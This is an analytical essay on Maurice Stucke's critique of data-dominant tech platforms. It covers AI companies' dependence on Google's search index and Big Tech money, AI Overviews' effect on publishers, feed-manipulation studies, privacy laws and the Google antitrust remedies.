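In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI started without a large consumer platform, which supports the critics. Stucke predicted that chatbots would have to use Google for grounding or fall behind, and so far neither company has fallen behind. But people judge models on programming, mathematics and many other tasks that don't require news, so a company could lead overall and still give worse answers about yesterday's election.

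According to Judge Mehta's 2025 opinion, Gemini used Google's search engine at the time and Microsoft's Copilot used Bing. OpenAI had begun to build its own index after problems with the quality of outside search providers. Many of the other leading models relied on Google, Bing or Brave, a much smaller search company. Brave claims to be the only independent company that sells access to a search engine covering the whole web, though it has an interest in saying so.

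Building a search engine is expensive, but an AI company could now conceivably afford it. Google estimated in 2020 that Apple would have to spend about $20 billion to build a search engine as good as Google's, and billions more each year to run it. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Such a company could pay for the computers and the index, but it couldn't buy years of records of what people clicked on.

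Anthropic's finances also show how closely the newcomers are tied to the data-opolies. Amazon has invested $18 billion in the company, and Google has an option to buy more shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after its planned stock offering, though their shares would generally carry no votes. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

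Google competes with Anthropic, sells it computing and owns part of it, which makes Google a frenemy in Stucke's sense. Because Google profits when Anthropic does well, it has less reason to sabotage Anthropic than a rival in which it has no stake. But if the newcomers win, some of the profit still goes to the companies they were supposed to displace. The critics have shown that a startup can enter the market without a data-opoly's data, but not that it can grow to Anthropic's size without a data-opoly's money and computers, and Barnett's own argument suggests that it can't.

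### The publishers' choice

News sites have long let Google copy their pages for its search index because Google sent them readers in return. In 2024 Google added AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, to its search results. Many people read the answer and never visit the sites that supplied the information.

As of 2025, a publisher could keep its work out of Google's AI Overviews only by leaving Google's search index and losing all its visitors from Google search. Stucke calls this a Hobson's choice. Judge Mehta agreed that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place", but he did not order Google to give them another option. Other AI companies lack this power over publishers, and OpenAI has signed licensing deals with News Corp, the Associated Press and Axel Springer. Google's power in search therefore lets it use material in its AI answers for free, while its competitors may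 have to pay for it.

Publishers say the losses are already large. Their trade group, the News/Media Alliance, told the court that AI-powered search reduces visits from search engines by 15% to 25%. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in 2025 and, by Stucke's account, argued that AI Overviews had reduced traffic to its sites by more than 33% since 2024. Business Insider cut about 21% of its staff in 2025 and blamed "extreme traffic drops". *The Washington Post* laid off a third of its staff in February 2026, partly because of declining traffic.

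Google's spokesperson replied that AI Overviews make people use search more, "creating new opportunities for content to be discovered". The first half of this appears to be true, since US searches on Google rose by 1.5% to 2% after AI Overviews arrived. But if each search sends 15% fewer readers to publishers, a 2% increase in searches still leaves them with about 13% fewer. When the government wanted to break up Google's advertising business in another antitrust case, Google argued that "the open web is already in rapid decline".

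Newspapers suffered heavy losses before AI Overviews existed, so AI Overviews can't have caused those losses. Newspapers' advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2006 to $9.8 billion in 2022, while subscription revenue rose only from $10.5 billion to $11.6 billion. Newsroom employment fell from 75,000 to under 30,000 between 2006 and 2021. Stucke also blames Google and Facebook for much of this earlier decline, since they took advertising revenue while using newspapers' work to attract readers. That is plausible, but advertisers would have moved online even in a competitive market, so monopoly can explain only part of the loss.

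### Political power

Monopolies have always been able to turn money into political influence. Stucke told the Canadian committee that DuPont once obtained tariffs on cellophane that protected its dominant share of the market. He thinks data-opolies have the further power to affect what people read and how they feel about it. He named bias, censorship and manipulation as three risks.

Stucke uses "bias" mainly to mean that platforms filter the news each person receives, which can leave people in an echo chamber. AI answers may add to the problem. Google typically supplies a model with only the first ten search results, so the answer is likely to omit a view that Google ranks eleventh, whereas someone using an ordinary search engine could turn to the second page. Meta also plans to tailor its AI assistant to each user's interests and to "how they think about the world". Stucke expects this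 to reinforce what people already believe.

A data-opoly can censor content simply by ranking it low. Americans on the left and right both worry about this, though they suspect different companies of suppressing different views. In February 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Apple about reports that Apple News promoted left-wing outlets and suppressed conservative ones. Officials can pressure a few large companies over the news they select, just as they can pressure them to hand over data.

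Stucke relies on a Facebook study for evidence of manipulation. In *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) studied 689,003 Facebook users who did not know they were in an experiment. For a week, Facebook showed one group fewer of their friends' positive posts and another group fewer of the negative ones. The users' own posts took on the mood of what they had been shown.

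The effects were tiny. The largest was a drop of about one positive word in every thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations, which nobody would notice in a friend. The researchers could detect it only because they had so many subjects. They also relied on word counts, which are an imperfect guide to how people felt. Stucke told the committee that the study shows data-opolies can affect "how we think and feel". The study is weak evidence for the claim about feelings, and it did not measure political opinions.

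Later experiments have measured effects on opinions directly. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, studied more than 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. These users spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes and their hostility toward the other party did not change significantly.

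Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find an effect from a more specific change. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, they recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign and moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in their feeds. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

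The two-point shift is small, but it took only ten days. The two results are compatible because a chronological feed removes all the algorithm's choices, good and bad, while the second experiment changed only the most hostile material. A platform could probably make its users slightly angrier at the other party, but neither experiment shows that it could decide how they vote.

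## What does Stucke want done, and would more competition help?

In his 2018 testimony, Stucke mainly wanted governments to enforce existing antitrust laws, and he cited the drop in US monopolization cases since the early 1970s. Soon after US authorities sued Google and Facebook in 2020, he wrote in *Antitrust Spring*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article, that the Justice Department had brought four monopolization cases during the twenty years of the Reagan and two Bush administrations.

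These counts show that enforcement became rarer, but they don't show that the older cases worked. The government sued AT&T in 1974 and broke it up ten years later. It also sued IBM in 1969, but dropped the case in 1982 after thousands of hours of testimony.

When the House of Commons committee asked what more enforcement would look like, Stucke agreed that it could mean blocking deals such as Facebook's purchase of Instagram. He also wanted merger reviews to cover more than prices, and he wanted new rules on privacy, data ownership and moving data between companies. The committee later recommended that the Canadian government study the harms data-opolies might cause.

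Even then, Stucke called antitrust "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for competition on privacy. He has since become more doubtful, and now argues that competition can make people worse off.

### When more competitors make things worse

Stucke and Ezrachi call this toxic competition, and Stucke's main example is behavioral advertising. A running magazine can sell shoe ads without knowing anything about a particular reader, but ads based on personal data earn more. The UK's competition authority estimated that publishers earned about 70% less when they couldn't sell personalized ads but their competitors could. So a news site that stopped tracking its readers on its own would lose much of its income, even if every news site would be happy to stop at the same time.

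The 70% figure applies to a publisher that gives up personalized ads while its competitors keep them. If all publishers had to give them up, advertisers couldn't move their money to one that still tracked people, so the loss would probably be smaller. A general rule is therefore more realistic than asking companies to restrain themselves.

Stucke also cites a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues on what holds people's attention. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, a browser extension tracked 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube. It hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group. These people spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and saw and clicked on fewer ads there. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on X. But they spent 22% more time (1.8 minutes a day) on platforms outside the experiment, mainly other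 social media such as Reddit.

Stucke concludes that a platform will lose revenue, and some users to competitors, if it removes toxic posts. The experiment supports this, but it changed what people saw without changing how many platforms were competing for them. A monopolist would also lose advertising revenue if its users spent less time on its site. So the experiment gives a reason why competition might not make social media less toxic, but it doesn't show that adding another competitor makes it more toxic.

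The second study he cites, of 51,680 political videos on TikTok during the 2024 US election campaign, suggests that insults add little to engagement. Partisan videos got about twice the engagement of nonpartisan ones, but toxic videos got only 2.3% more interactions than the rest.

### If competition doesn't cure the harm, is monopoly its cause?

More competition probably would not reduce some of the harms on Stucke's list, because smaller companies also track people and compete for their attention. Taboola, which recommends articles and ads on other companies' websites, reached nearly 600 million people a day in 2023. Publishers use such services to compete with Google and Meta, and Taboola tells investors that the more people read, the more a site can earn from them. If Facebook and a dozen smaller companies would all do these things, the cause is how they make money.

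Stucke (2025), in *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, addresses this problem with a scheme from the International Competition Network, an association of competition agencies. In many cases, such as an ordinary price-fixing cartel, privacy isn't at issue. In others, companies compete on privacy, and more competition improves it. But where companies profit by using people's data against their interests, more competition can reduce privacy. Privacy and competition can also conflict when companies have good incentives, for example if a privacy law prevents a new AI company from getting the data it needs.

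Apple shows how much a company's source of revenue matters. It makes much of its money selling devices, so it can use privacy to attract customers. When it required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, about 75% of users had refused by April 2022. This complicates Stucke's theory, because Apple, which he counts as a data-opoly, gave people a protection that competition among advertising companies had not given them.

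*The Antitrust and Privacy Interface* is more hopeful about competition. It argues that if customers care about privacy, sound antitrust enforcement can improve privacy even without new privacy laws, because companies respond to changes in their competitors' policies. The American Antitrust Institute disagrees. It argues that even a perfectly competitive market can't be expected to provide the right amount of privacy, and that stretching antitrust law to fill the gap could weaken antitrust law.

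Monopoly is a better explanation for the harms to businesses. Google could bury competing shopping sites because shoppers had nowhere else to search, and it could raise the price of text ads because advertisers had few alternatives. More competition would clearly help those businesses. It would also help users if a new competitor made its money another way, but Stucke is right that a second Facebook with the same business model might not help them.

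### Breakups, ownership and moving data

This distinction explains why Stucke supports breakups but doesn't expect them to protect privacy. In *Antitrust Spring*, he included them among the ten most promising reforms. But he told Parramore that if Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became separate companies, they would still compete to "attract us, addict us, and then manipulate behavior". A breakup might at least give app makers and advertisers more choice. He also wants tougher merger review, because Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple had bought more than 500 companies since 1998 and US agencies had blocked none of those deals.

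Stucke mentioned data ownership as an option in 2018, but later turned against relying on it. Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly told Congress after the Cambridge Analytica scandal that users owned their data. Ownership gave them little protection, because Facebook can demand access to the data as a condition of using the service. It also can't stop one person's data from exposing someone else, as when the police use a man's DNA test to identify his cousin.

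Data portability, the right to take one's data to another company, helps most when old data stays useful, as photos do. Stucke's counterexample is live navigation. A driver can give a new app a record of last year's trips, but the app needs current traffic data from thousands of other drivers.

A duty to share data with competitors could supply that continuing flow. Stucke favors such a duty in some cases, provided it protects people's privacy. But if the competitors also depend on behavioral advertising, sharing would give more companies the means to target people. Sharing makes most sense for data that improves a product without identifying anyone, such as total traffic on a road.

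### What have Europe's laws changed?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies may use personal data. Stucke finds it hard to see any effect on behavioral advertising. Meta's revenue from advertising to Europeans grew 218%, from $3.0 billion in the first quarter of 2018 to $9.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Its advertising revenue in the United States and Canada grew 228% over the same period.

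Comparing Meta's European revenue with its North American revenue is more useful than looking at Europe alone, and the comparison suggests that the law did little to slow Meta's growth. But revenue doesn't measure privacy, since Meta could earn more while using less data about each person. Miller, in *How Privacy Policies Shape the Future of the Online Economy*, also finds that privacy regulation in Europe and the United States has not fundamentally changed the industry's business model. Stucke blames gaps in the GDPR and weak enforcement by Ireland, whose regulator oversees both Google and Meta.

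The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) directly addresses the power of the largest platforms. Article 5 requires these companies to get a user's consent before combining personal data from their different services or using data from other companies' sites for advertising. Europeans can now keep Meta from combining their Facebook and Instagram data.

In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users either pay for a version without ads or let Meta combine their data. The fine equaled about two days of Meta's advertising revenue in Europe, but the order to comply mattered more. That December, Meta committed to offering Europeans a version with less personalized ads.

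In his interview with Parramore, Stucke called Europe's proposals necessary but not sufficient, because none had "really taken on behavioral advertising". The action against Meta partly addresses that criticism. But the DMA covers only the largest platforms, and those platforms can still profile people who consent.

### How can an opt-out help Google?

With no general federal privacy law, twenty US states had passed their own by mid-2025, covering about half the population. All twenty let people opt out of some targeted advertising. In nineteen, however, the opt-out doesn't cover first-party data, meaning data that a company collects on its own sites and apps. (California makes an exception for sensitive data.)

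Suppose someone in one of these states reads a newspaper article about Portugal, then searches for flights on Google and watches a YouTube video about Lisbon. The newspaper knows only about the article, so it needs trackers on other sites to learn that this reader may want a hotel. If the reader opts out, the newspaper can no longer use that outside data to choose ads. Google can still use the search and the video because it owns both services. It loses the data from its trackers on other companies' sites, but keeps far more data than the newspaper does.

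*The New Antitrust/Data Privacy Law Interface* (2021) warned that privacy law might clash with antitrust at the margins, and this would be an example. Stucke explains convincingly how it happens, but he doesn't measure the effect on publishers or on Google. He also argues that very few people will opt out. At one minute per site, someone who visits 130 websites a day would need more than two hours to opt out of them all. If so few people opt out, the laws can't help Google much either. The effect could grow as more people use browser settings that opt out of many sites at once, which some states allow.

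The right to opt out of profiling is narrower still. Eighteen states offer it, but seventeen of them limit it to decisions about important matters such as loans, housing and jobs. California was still writing its rules in mid-2025. Eleven states also let a company avoid the opt-out by involving a person in the process, however slightly. A gambling app can therefore keep using profiles to tempt people back.

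### Advertising first, then antitrust

Stucke wants governments to change companies' incentives before adding competitors. He has argued for banning behavioral advertising, or at least requiring companies to get people's permission first. The rule would cover a company's own data and public information as well as data from trackers. Companies could still show ads based on the page someone is reading or what they just searched for. He also wants people to be able to opt out of all profiling, because casinos and political campaigns would still have reasons to profile people without behavioral advertising.

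He has some public support. In a 2021 US survey, 81% of people said they would rather keep their data private, even if it meant less relevant ads. Connecticut has already made targeted advertising to anyone under 18 opt-in.

The advertising industry opposes such rules, arguing that they would hurt advertisers, consumers and publishers, and reduce access to free products, according to *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* by Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti. The effect on publishers is a serious concern, since many news sites are already struggling. Stucke's rule would be easier on publishers than the current opt-outs in one respect, because Google and Meta would need permission too.

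Asking permission may not work, however, because people can't do without the service, which is also why Stucke distrusts privacy policies. Most iPhone users refused tracking when Apple asked, but they could refuse and keep using the app. Many state laws forbid companies to punish people for using their privacy rights, though with exceptions. An opt-in rule would need a strong version of that protection, or Facebook could shut out anyone who refused.

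The rule would also affect some data-opolies more than others. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and relies heavily on what it knows about each person. Google can show a hotel ad to someone who searches for "hotel in Lisbon" without knowing anything else about them. So Stucke's first reform might leave much of Google's search business intact, and antitrust law would still have to deal with it.

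### The Google search remedies

After finding that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, Judge Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025. He barred Google from making exclusive contracts for its search engine and several other products, but let it keep paying companies such as Apple for default placement. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some data with qualified competitors, including a one-time snapshot of parts of its search index.

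Stucke calls part of the judge's reasoning "baffling". The judge said he wanted to keep Google's dominance in search from spreading to generative AI, but he did not forbid Google from favoring its own products or retaliating against companies that challenged it. He also rejected the government's proposal to end the publishers' Hobson's choice. Stucke notes that another federal appeals court had recently stressed how much freedom judges have in choosing remedies.

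Judge Mehta had reasons for restraint. The government had proved its case about Google's contracts with companies that distribute its search engine, not about its treatment of publishers. No publisher had testified, and the judge wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". He also thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, which was some evidence for his view.

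OpenAI and Anthropic have since kept up with Google, which supports the judge's view that AI companies can compete. But it doesn't show that a one-time snapshot is enough, because the snapshot soon goes out of date. Stucke's criticism is strongest on this point, since the judge rejected regular updates as more than was needed to undo the harm from Google's illegal conduct.

The case also shows how slow antitrust can be. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closed an investigation of Google in 2013 despite dissent from its staff. The Justice Department opened a new investigation in 2019, sued in 2020, and won in 2024. Google appealed in January 2026, the same month its market value reached $4 trillion. The federal government and several states also appealed, seeking stronger remedies, and Stucke expected the appeals to take several more years. In a separate case, a federal court in Virginia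 ruled in April 2025 that Google had also illegally monopolized parts of the market for online advertising technology, and the government asked for a breakup.

### A bill for the states

Stucke wants states to pass the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2021. The bill would generally bar the largest platforms from favoring their own products or discriminating between similar businesses that depend on them. For example, Google could not give Gemini better search results than it gives competing chatbots. A platform that wanted an exception would have to prove it deserved one.

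The bill specifies which platforms it covers, so a court would not have to define a market first, the step on which the FTC lost its case against Meta. Stucke also wants states to copy the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which could stop Google from owning both its search engine and a chatbot that relies on it. Neither bill received a floor vote in Congress, which he attributes partly to lobbying by the data-opolies.

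State laws could bring faster results than another ten-year lawsuit, but they would face resistance. Stucke suggests updating the bills to cover AI, which President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating. Google might also change its conduct only in the states that required it to.

Neither bill would restrict behavioral advertising. If a state passed them without Stucke's privacy rules, a chatbot company could compete with Google on fairer terms but would still have a strong incentive to collect its users' secrets and use them to sell targeted ads.
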